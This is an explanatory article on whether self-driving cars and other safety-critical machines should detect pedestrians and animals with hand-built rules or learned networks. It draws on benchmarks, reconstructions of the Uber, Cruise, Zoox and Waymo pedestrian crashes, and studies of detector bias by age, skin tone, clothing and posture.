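# Hand-built or learned: how safety-critical AI should detect people and other moral patients

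## What is a hand-built detector for people, and where in a machine could it sit?

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and power saws can injure people and animals, so their designers need a way for the machine to detect a body in its path. A hand-built detector uses a decision rule that designers wrote themselves, such as "if this electrical reading jumps, stop the motor". A learned detector, usually a neural network, gets its rule from training. People mark the pedestrians in many photographs or laser scans, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the marks.

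For more than two decades, most self-driving cars ran on separately engineered, heavily hand-tuned modules. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) date the decisive turn towards learned systems to 2024 and 2025. The open questions are whether any hand-built part should stay and what it would be for. These are partly moral questions, because only some of the things a machine can hit have interests of their own.

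### Why a missed person differs from a missed cone

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, such as a person or a sentient animal. Philosophers more often say that such a being has "moral status". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if its suffering gives people some reason to prevent that suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Many philosophers add that anyone who ignores such reasons without justification wrongs the being itself.

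Objects are not moral patients. Paintings and cars lack moral status because they lack interests, according to *Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, and the same is true of a traffic cone. Flattening a cone may cost the road crew money, and if it marked a trench, the next driver may end up in it, but these harms fall on people and the cone itself is not wronged.

Some of the scores engineers use reflect this difference more than others. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, with a standard test for detectors. The test's main measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. It is an average over ten classes of object, with "pedestrian" and "traffic cone" each counting for a tenth. If a detector gets worse at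 pedestrians and better at cones by the same amount, its mAP stays the same.

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that grades planned driving paths, does draw a line. Its score for a path is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

where EP stands for progress along the route, TTC for the time margin before a collision, C for comfort, DAC for staying on drivable ground and NC for "no collisions". NC drops to 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, and to 0.5 if it hits a static object. So an otherwise perfect path earns 1, the same path through a bollard earns 0.5, and through a pedestrian it earns nothing. Since hitting another car also earns nothing, the rule really separates road users from fixtures, which only roughly matches the line between moral patients and everything else. Animals do not appear on its list of road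 users.

### One pedestrian's way through a driving system

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) divides driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. It then divides perception into detection, tracking and prediction. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

A machine must first sense its surroundings. The cars that recorded nuScenes carried six cameras taking 12 images a second, five radars, and a lidar that swept the full circle 20 times a second. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The three kinds of sensor complement one another. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo says that lidar provides precise geometry, cameras capture signs and colours, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust.

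Detection then establishes that something occupies a patch of road, and classification labels it, here as "pedestrian". Most networks do both in one pass, but they are separate tasks. A system can perform class-agnostic detection, which means reporting that something is there without classifying it.

Tracking links the woman's box in one frame to her box in the next, so the car can identify her as the same person over time and estimate her speed. Prediction extends her path. Moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 metres per second, and the car needs 2.9 seconds to reach her path. At that speed she would walk about 3.7 metres in that time, roughly the width of a lane. Planning picks a trajectory that slows the car, and control turns that trajectory into brake pressure. With hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared), the car stops in about 14 metres, which leaves a little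 under two seconds for all the steps before the brakes take effect.

Errors pass down this chain. The planner will not brake for a pedestrian the detector missed, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) points out. Unstable labels also cause harm. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, a safety specialist at Bosch, described a network that scores an object as 83% pedestrian in one video frame, then as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign in the next, almost identical frame. Changing labels like these contributed to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

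Some newer systems have no such chain to inspect. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in 2024, with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of written rules with a single network running from camera input to steering and braking. There is no obvious place inside such a network for a hand-built pedestrian detector, so it would have to sit outside the network or be used during training. Waymo's approach falls in between. The model in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is trained as one connected whole but still outputs explicit objects and their attributes, which other components can check.

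### Two kinds of error

A detector can miss a pedestrian (a false negative) or report one who is not there (a false positive). Most detectors produce a score, and a designer picks the threshold above which the system acts. The invented numbers below show what moving the threshold does for a stretch of road with 100 pedestrians and many posts, bushes and posters.

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | False negatives | False positives |
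|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 147 |

Lowering the setting from 0.8 to 0.5 finds 12 more people but adds 19 false alarms. Lowering it again to 0.2 finds only 6 more, with about 20 additional false alarms for each. False alarms can also cause harm, since a car that brakes hard for a bush may get hit from behind. No setting in the table eliminates both errors, and reducing one without increasing the other requires a better detector or a second source of evidence.

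Deniz and Koçyiğit's system uses SAM3, a network that outlines whatever a text prompt names, and places the outlined objects in three dimensions with lidar. When they lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of reported boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291. The test data contain about 122,000 objects that count towards the score, and each can match only one box, so more than half of the boxes at the lower threshold matched none of them. Average precision still rose by 0.067 for pedestrians and 0.010 for cars. Pedestrians gained more because the network gives small objects low scores. Low-scoring false positives would matter more to a car's passengers than they do to a benchmark result, but a fixed threshold that suits cars will still tend to miss people.

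### Degrees of hand-building

Few detectors are entirely hand-built, but one used in a table saw comes close. *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, written for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes how the inventor Steve Gass put a small voltage on the blade. Contact with a hand changes the current, which triggers a brake that jams an aluminium lock into the blade and stops it in under five milliseconds. This works because skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, as ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* notes. The trigger responds only to conductive contact, so it also fires for things that are not moral patients, such as the hot dogs Gass used to test his prototype before he tried his own finger. Its lack of range is tolerable in a saw but makes it useless for a car, which has to detect people before it touches them.

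A geometric rule applied to lidar points can detect objects at a distance. Depth Clustering, an algorithm covered in *A Technical Survey and Evaluation of Traditional Point Cloud Clustering Methods* (2021), computes the angle between the laser beam and the line joining two neighbouring points. If the angle exceeds 10 degrees, it assigns the points to the same object. At about 20 metres, two beams 0.2 degrees apart land some 7 centimetres from each other. If one point lies 5 centimetres deeper than the other, the angle is about 54 degrees and the rule joins them. If it lies a metre deeper, the angle is 4 degrees and the rule separates them. At that distance, the rule would merge a wall with someone standing less than about 40 centimetres in front of it. Designers chose the 10-degree threshold, and anyone can work out its effects by hand. The rule doesn't identify which objects are people.

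People are much harder to capture in a formula in camera images, and for years engineers designed part of the detector by hand and trained the rest. In *Histograms of oriented gradients for human detection* (2005), Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed a detector to measure how strongly edges run in each direction within small cells of the picture. A training algorithm then used example images with and without people to set the weight of each measurement. This is strictly a learned detector, since its final decision rule comes from data, but its designers fixed in advance everything the rule could take into account.

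A hand-written rule can also come after the network. Deniz and Koçyiğit took CenterPoint, a learned detector that works from lidar alone, and checked each of its boxes against SAM3's outlines in the camera images. If an outline of the same class overlaps the box, the box keeps its score. If only outlines of other classes overlap it, the rule multiplies the score by 0.85. If no outline overlaps it, the rule multiplies the score by 0.6. This three-line rule raised mAP from 0.596 to 0.630 with no further training. But if the cameras miss a real pedestrian in the dark, the rule could cut a lidar score of 0.5 to 0.3, which may be below the threshold at which the car reacts. Burton suggested a written rule with the opposite effect, that a pedestrian in the centre of an image should not vanish from another taken milliseconds later.

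Even a fully learned detector contains a human decision, because somebody chose its categories. Apperceptive, in *Computer vision is badly defined*, stresses that supervised learning takes its labels as given, although people supply them and must settle awkward cases such as a drawing of a bus. Caesar and colleagues annotated 23 classes, then merged similar ones and dropped the rare ones for their detection test. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". The classes for wheelchairs, strollers and animals became "void", so a detector loses no points for ignoring them. Deniz and Koçyiğit used a network that takes its categories as words. The prompt "person" also picked out figures on billboards, so they switched to "pedestrian", a hand-built component that changed what the system detected as a person.

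### Four jobs for a hand-built detector

Someone could sensibly reject a hand-built detector for one job and insist on it for another, because the jobs tolerate different errors.

The most demanding role for a hand-built detector is to be the only detector. It has that role in Gass's saw, where one physical property separates hands from nearly everything else that touches the blade. Traffic has no such property. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that the range of driving situations is effectively unlimited, so engineers cannot write a rule for each. Waymo likewise prefers to let data determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". Waymo is defending its own design, though its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

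A runtime check is a second component that monitors the main system while it operates and can override it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs a classical lidar algorithm beside the learned software and stops the car if the learned part has missed an obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (2022), which introduced the design, uses an algorithm called Depth Clustering to separate points on the ground from points on obstacles. A detector used this way needs a detectability model, which is a derived statement of the obstacle sizes and distances at which the algorithm must succeed. The algorithm's simple geometry makes it possible to derive one. The detector does not need to recognise people. Its weakness is false positives, each of which can bring the car to a full stop. A runtime check does not have to be hand-built. Waymo checks planned paths with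 a separate AI system, though that system enforces fixed physical limits and traffic laws.

A hand-built component can also supply a training signal, meaning a label, reward or error that tells a learning system what to learn. NAVSIM's collision rule already does this. *iPad* (2025) applies it to the paths that a driving network proposes during training, and *FlowR2A* (2026) still uses the same values of 0 and 0.5. But the rule only sets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, and it relies on labelled boxes in the driving data to show where pedestrians are. A hand-built detector could help produce such labels by flagging rough candidates from which a network then learns a better category, much as some psychologists think newborns' preference for face-like patterns helps them learn about faces. The detector could be slow because it would never have to run in the moving car. Its systematic mistakes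 would matter more than its random ones, because the network could learn to copy them.

The remaining job for a hand-built detector is to direct the network's attention. Bansal and colleagues describe a problem they call priority inversion, in which networks spend equal computation on every part of a scene and so may process empty sky before a pedestrian. Several research groups have used outside components or simple heuristics to rank regions of an image or lidar scan, and a crude person detector could do that ranking. If it misses a pedestrian, the harm depends on what happens to low-ranked regions. If the network still processes them, only later, the car loses a fraction of a second. If the system discards them to save time, the network never receives the region containing the pedestrian and cannot correct the miss.

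## What went wrong when self-driving cars hit pedestrians?

Few crashes between self-driving cars and pedestrians have been publicly reconstructed in detail. The two most detailed reconstructions cover an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. In both cases, the car's sensors had detected the woman several seconds before the car hit her. A second, hand-built detector would therefore have helped only if its output had changed what the car did next, which depended heavily on rules designers had already written.

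### Tempe, March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at 44 mph (about 20 metres per second), and she was crossing from its left to its right. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the car's log of the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

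| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels up the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stays still after each switch, otherwise travels up the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
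| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels up the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The software labelled unknown objects "other" and never labelled her a pedestrian. These figures replace the slightly different ones in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the emergency at 1.3 seconds.

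The labels mattered because the software forecast an object's movement from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For instance, the software normally assumed that a vehicle in a lane would drive along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting the woman for a full second, in which someone at ordinary walking pace covers more than a metre. That should have been enough to show that she was crossing. But her label had just changed from "other" to "vehicle", so the software discarded those positions and forecast that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software used the goal for that class and forecast that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

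At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software had gone back to labelling her "other". It assigned no goal to objects with that label, so it predicted that she would stand still and planned to pass on her right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

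The car did not brake hard even then. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, a rule called "action suppression" held back the brakes for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the rule out of concern about false alarms. After that second, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, another rule stopped the system from using it just to reduce the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

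The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of each rule's effect. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from then on would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. But because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The one-second suppression of braking therefore made rather little difference by itself. To stop short of her within its own limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was still forecasting that a "bicycle" would continue along the next lane.

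Most of these faults were in rules that designers had written: the rule that wiped the history, the rule that unknown objects stand still, and the limits on braking. The unstable label was very probably a failure of a learned component, since the NTSB says that development of such systems relies on machine learning, though it does not describe the inside of Uber's classifier. Designers had also set up the software so that it did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept detecting the person and labelling them a pedestrian. This gap is hard to excuse, because Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, the operators told investigators that they encountered them, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

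A hand-built person detector could have changed the outcome at one point in this sequence. If it had reported a pedestrian steadily from about four seconds out, the software would have kept her earlier positions, and her measured motion would have shown her heading across the car's lane while there was still time to stop. It is less clear that any hand-built detector of the time could have done this. A person pushing a bicycle, seen from the side at night, is hard to describe in a written rule, and a rule tuned to upright human outlines might have been as inconsistent as the classifier. It would have been easier to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, as Uber later did, or to brake for anything moving into the lane, whatever its label.

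Some experiments tested whether a second detector would have helped. The Volvo's own emergency braking system, City Safety, could recognise pedestrians. Uber had switched it off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. City Safety avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but in most cases slowing the car gave her time to get clear. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are optimistic. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the conditions on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting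 it.

These tests are good evidence for having an independent second system that can apply the brakes itself. They are weaker evidence for building that system by hand, because the NTSB does not say whether City Safety recognises pedestrians through written rules or through training.

Uber ran a simulation too, using its software of September 2018. The software labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking in time to prevent the crash. Uber had changed both its perception and its rules by then, so the simulation can't separate their effects. Engineers who already know how a crash happened can also usually make new software handle it. Uber also removed action suppression and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. It reported no rise in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

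The NTSB named the operator, not a software fault, as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and had looked down towards it 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the collision. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on a human to cover for known gaps in the software, and people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures.

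### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise car had labelled the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and released Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street against the signal. The Cruise car's lidar first registered her 38 seconds before the car hit her, and the software tracked her as a pedestrian while she walked across the car's lane and into the next one. A Nissan with a human driver struck her there at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her.

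Within a second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software was labeling her only intermittently. Its last correct label came about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car started to brake and steer away 0.25 seconds before impact because it had detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it had no reliable label for what was there. This class-agnostic detection came so late that the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

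Exponent calculated that the car had to request the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid touching her, which was the moment she landed. No detector that waited for a body on the road could have prevented that first impact, although a faster one might have softened it. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed. The software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman separately and did not consider that they might collide. Based on Exponent's figures, a rule to brake hard as soon as a vehicle hits someone in the next lane would seem to have left enough time. Exponent is more cautious and concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

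The dragging was a separate failure. After any contact, the software estimated what the car had hit and which part of the car had hit it, then chose a stopping manoeuvre. Cruise's designers had written a cautious rule for the first estimate, which counted anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object, including an object with no label, as a "vulnerable road user", meaning a person on the road outside a vehicle. The software therefore treated the woman as a person for this purpose, and Exponent found that the intermittent labels did not affect what the car did after the collision.

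The second estimate was wrong. To locate the contact, the software used the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, the relevant lidars had a clear line of sight only to the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane, and the tracked position did not match where she was. The software recorded a side impact, although she was in front of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the rules only required the car to pull over to the outermost lane to get clear of traffic.

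The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not classify the spot as a valid stopping place. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres).

The car stopped because of a check unrelated to detecting people. As the woman's body resisted the car's movement, the left rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The accumulated difference put the car into a "degraded state", a category for malfunctions, which in this case required an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after first touching her. Throughout that time, the left-side camera had her feet and lower legs in view. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

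A conventional pedestrian detector, hand-built or learned, would have had little to work with, because only a pair of legs remained in view, at ground level beside a wheel. A detector made for that view might have kept the car still. A simpler rule that requires no recognition would also have kept it still: after contact with anything that may be a person, the car stays put until a human has looked. Exponent observes that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's software had registered a collision and classed the object as a possible person, which was enough information to apply such a rule, but its own rules allowed the car to move.

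California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation three weeks later. The state said it did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

### People on the ground, and a child between two cars

An incident similar to the Cruise failure happened on 8 May 2025, again in San Francisco. An electric scooter collided with an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, and the rider fell beside it. Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi was moving at the time. Claims Journal (2025) describes it as turning at low speed, while the company statement quoted in heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* describes it as stopped and then starting to move. In both accounts, it continued its turn, then stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries.

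Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles. It described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. When the car was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, it could drive off without continuing to detect a person lying at certain points immediately next to it. Zoox's update improved the tracking and added protection against moving while a vulnerable road user is near.

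A hand-built detector looks most useful in this crash. As with the table saw, the range is very short and the action is simple. A sensor that reports any low object close to the wheels could hold a stationary car in place, without having to distinguish a fallen rider from a bag of rubbish. A false alarm would make the passengers wait while a remote operator checked the cameras. Such a detector would probably have kept the Cruise car still too, if it had covered the area under the bumper and been able to block the pull-over manoeuvre.

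False alarms do much more harm when the car is moving, as Zoox's record also shows. NHTSA investigated unexpected hard braking by Zoox's vehicles and determined that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injury. So a detector that triggers braking too readily can hurt the kind of people it is meant to protect. Uber's worry about false alarms in 2018 was reasonable, though its remedy was bad.

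Detection seems to have worked in the most closely examined pedestrian crash of 2026. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026).

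Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the approach speed and the braking, but don't give the impact speed or the time of detection.

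If Waymo's account is right, no person detector of any kind would have helped much, since a camera or lidar can't detect a child through an SUV. The car's speed mattered more. Over a fixed distance of hard braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 289 − 36 = 253, but the square of 15 is only 225. If the Waymo car had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the place where it hit her. The car's speed was legal, because the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit.

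NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car showed enough of this kind of caution, given the nearby school, the time of day and the other children in the area. A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), safety experts similarly said that quick reactions help prevent crashes, but so do context, judgment and driving experience. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this, because it appears to assume that the hypothetical human driver approached at the same speed as the robotaxi. A written rule could require more caution, for instance by limiting cars to 15 mph on every street around a school at drop-off time. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its findings in March 2026.

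### How often do these crashes happen?

Crashes with a published reconstruction are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, so estimating how often self-driving cars crash also requires data on how far they drive. Waymo's data is by far the best documented. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure covers injury crashes of every kind, most of which have little to do with detecting pedestrians.

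An earlier Waymo release, covering about 127 million miles, does report pedestrian injuries separately. It gives 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, or 48 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those two numbers imply about 52 such crashes for human drivers and about 4 for Waymo's cars. A count that small depends partly on luck. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 1 to 10 such crashes over that distance in the long run could plausibly have had 4, so the true reduction might be anywhere from about 80% to 98%, even if the human benchmark were exact. An 80% reduction would still be a very large improvement.

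The comparison has other limits. Waymo conducted it, and it covers only Waymo's cars. It would count Santa Monica as an injury crash, just as it would a crash in which the software never detected the pedestrian. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, including crashes that provide no evidence about its detectors because no person detector in its cars could have prevented the injuries. In Miami Beach in July 2026, for example, a passenger car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a stationary Waymo car, according to the operator's account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles the same month, a driver critically injured a woman pushing a cart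 across the street and then swerved into a Waymo car, which had not touched her.

A crash rate also measures the whole driving system. Waymo's low figure could come from better detection, lower speeds, quicker braking or the absence of drunk and distracted drivers, and the published totals do not separate these. They also do not show whether the remaining errors affect some groups of people more than others. If a detector missed wheelchair users ten times as often as other pedestrians, four injury crashes in 127 million miles would be far too few to reveal it.

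## Which people do pedestrian detectors miss most often?

To find out which groups detectors miss most often, some researchers run them on street photographs labeled with each pedestrian's age, skin tone or posture. Others drive cars at a dummy on a test track and vary its clothing. The evidence is strongest for children and people in reflective clothing, and there is almost none for wheelchair users or people lying in the road.

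### Children

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight learned detectors on 8,311 street images from four public collections. Two annotators judged from appearance whether each person was a child or an adult, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or noticeably hidden. That left 20,115 people, only 591 of them children. A detector counted as finding a person if its box and the labelled box overlapped by more than half of their combined area.

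The researchers later revised the work and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the latest version, the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. All eight did worse on children, and the gap was about as wide in rain as in dry weather.

The averages cover very different detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children. PRNet, the worst, missed about 44% and 61%. A child is much safer in front of Faster R-CNN, even though PRNet is fairer when judged by ratios. PRNet missed children 1.4 times as often as adults, while Faster R-CNN missed them five times as often. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found the same pattern in an older set of detectors. The best of them missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it missed fewer children than the runner-up did. So it makes sense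 to look first at the share of children a detector misses, and then at the gap between children and adults.

A car would miss fewer children than the 44% missed in single photographs, because its camera takes many pictures as it approaches and most self-driving cars also carry lidar. If each miss were independent of the last, a child would go undetected in six pictures in a row less than 1% of the time. But misses are correlated, because half a second later the child is still small and often in the same posture. The real rate is somewhere between these two figures, and these photographs aren't enough to estimate it.

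### Skin tone

The first version of the study by Li and colleagues took its title from a different result, that the detectors missed an average of 38.58% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of light-skinned ones, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. News outlets reported this result widely, and the OECD classed it as an "AI Incident" in *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI harms.

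The finding does not hold in the latest version, where the gap is 0.44 points. Nearly all of the original gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, whose gaps were 31 and 28 points; the other six averaged about 0.2. In the first version, YOLOX missed 35% of dark-skinned people in daylight. In the latest, it missed 3.5% in dry weather, compared with 4.2% of light-skinned people. Such a large change in two detectors very probably means the first analysis contained an error.

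The skin-tone labels came from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), for which online workers sorted pedestrians in US driving images into lighter and darker skin types. Wilson and colleagues then compared eight detectors. When a detector's box had to overlap the labelled box by at least 75%, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box can misplace the edge of a body by some centimetres, which is much less dangerous than missing a person.

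The comparison also included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score from a sample that small could be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. Neither study is good evidence that detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often. A modest gap at night is still possible because Wilson's test images included just 15 darker-skinned people in the dark.

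### Reflective clothing

Clothing is easier to test, because experimenters can change it and keep everything else the same. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) did this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They drove three ordinary 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a dark road. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Overhead lighting at the crosswalk was off, at 10 lux, or at the 20 lux that US authorities recommend.

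The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Subaru Forester in one of 53. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average before reaching the dummy in runs with low-beam headlights.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
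|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Each number comes from at most six runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. The zeros for reflective strips are harder to attribute to chance, because neither car slowed at any lighting level, whichever side the dummy came from. Strips on the joints help human drivers, who recognise the moving pattern as someone walking. Kidd and Spivey don't know why the cars failed, but they suggest that the strips may have broken up the dark figure, so that the software registered separate pieces instead of a complete human form.

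The Honda had earned a rating of "advanced" in the institute's night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design their systems around the dummies. The Subaru's near-perfect record shows that the task was possible with 2023 technology.

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might keep the outline of the body intact. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the US motoring organisation AAA, describes tests of such clothing with a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3, all from 2024 or 2025. At night, the cars avoided a dummy in ordinary clothes in 60% of runs, whereas in AAA's 2019 tests no car did. By day, they avoided a dummy in full high-visibility workwear 95% of the time, according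 to an AAA fact sheet (2025). At night, the workwear improved some cars' performance but made the dummy undetectable to others.

Both organisations tested whole braking systems from the outside. Their results can't reveal whether a written rule or a trained network was at fault.

### Posture, wheelchairs and things people carry

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied posture on a much larger scale. They used the marked joints of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities to calculate whether each person's legs were together and whether an elbow was bent. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors they tested missed 22% of people on average. The detectors missed people with straight legs held together, the usual stance of someone waiting at a kerb, 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. They also missed people more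 often from the side, the usual view of someone crossing in front of a car, than from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3).

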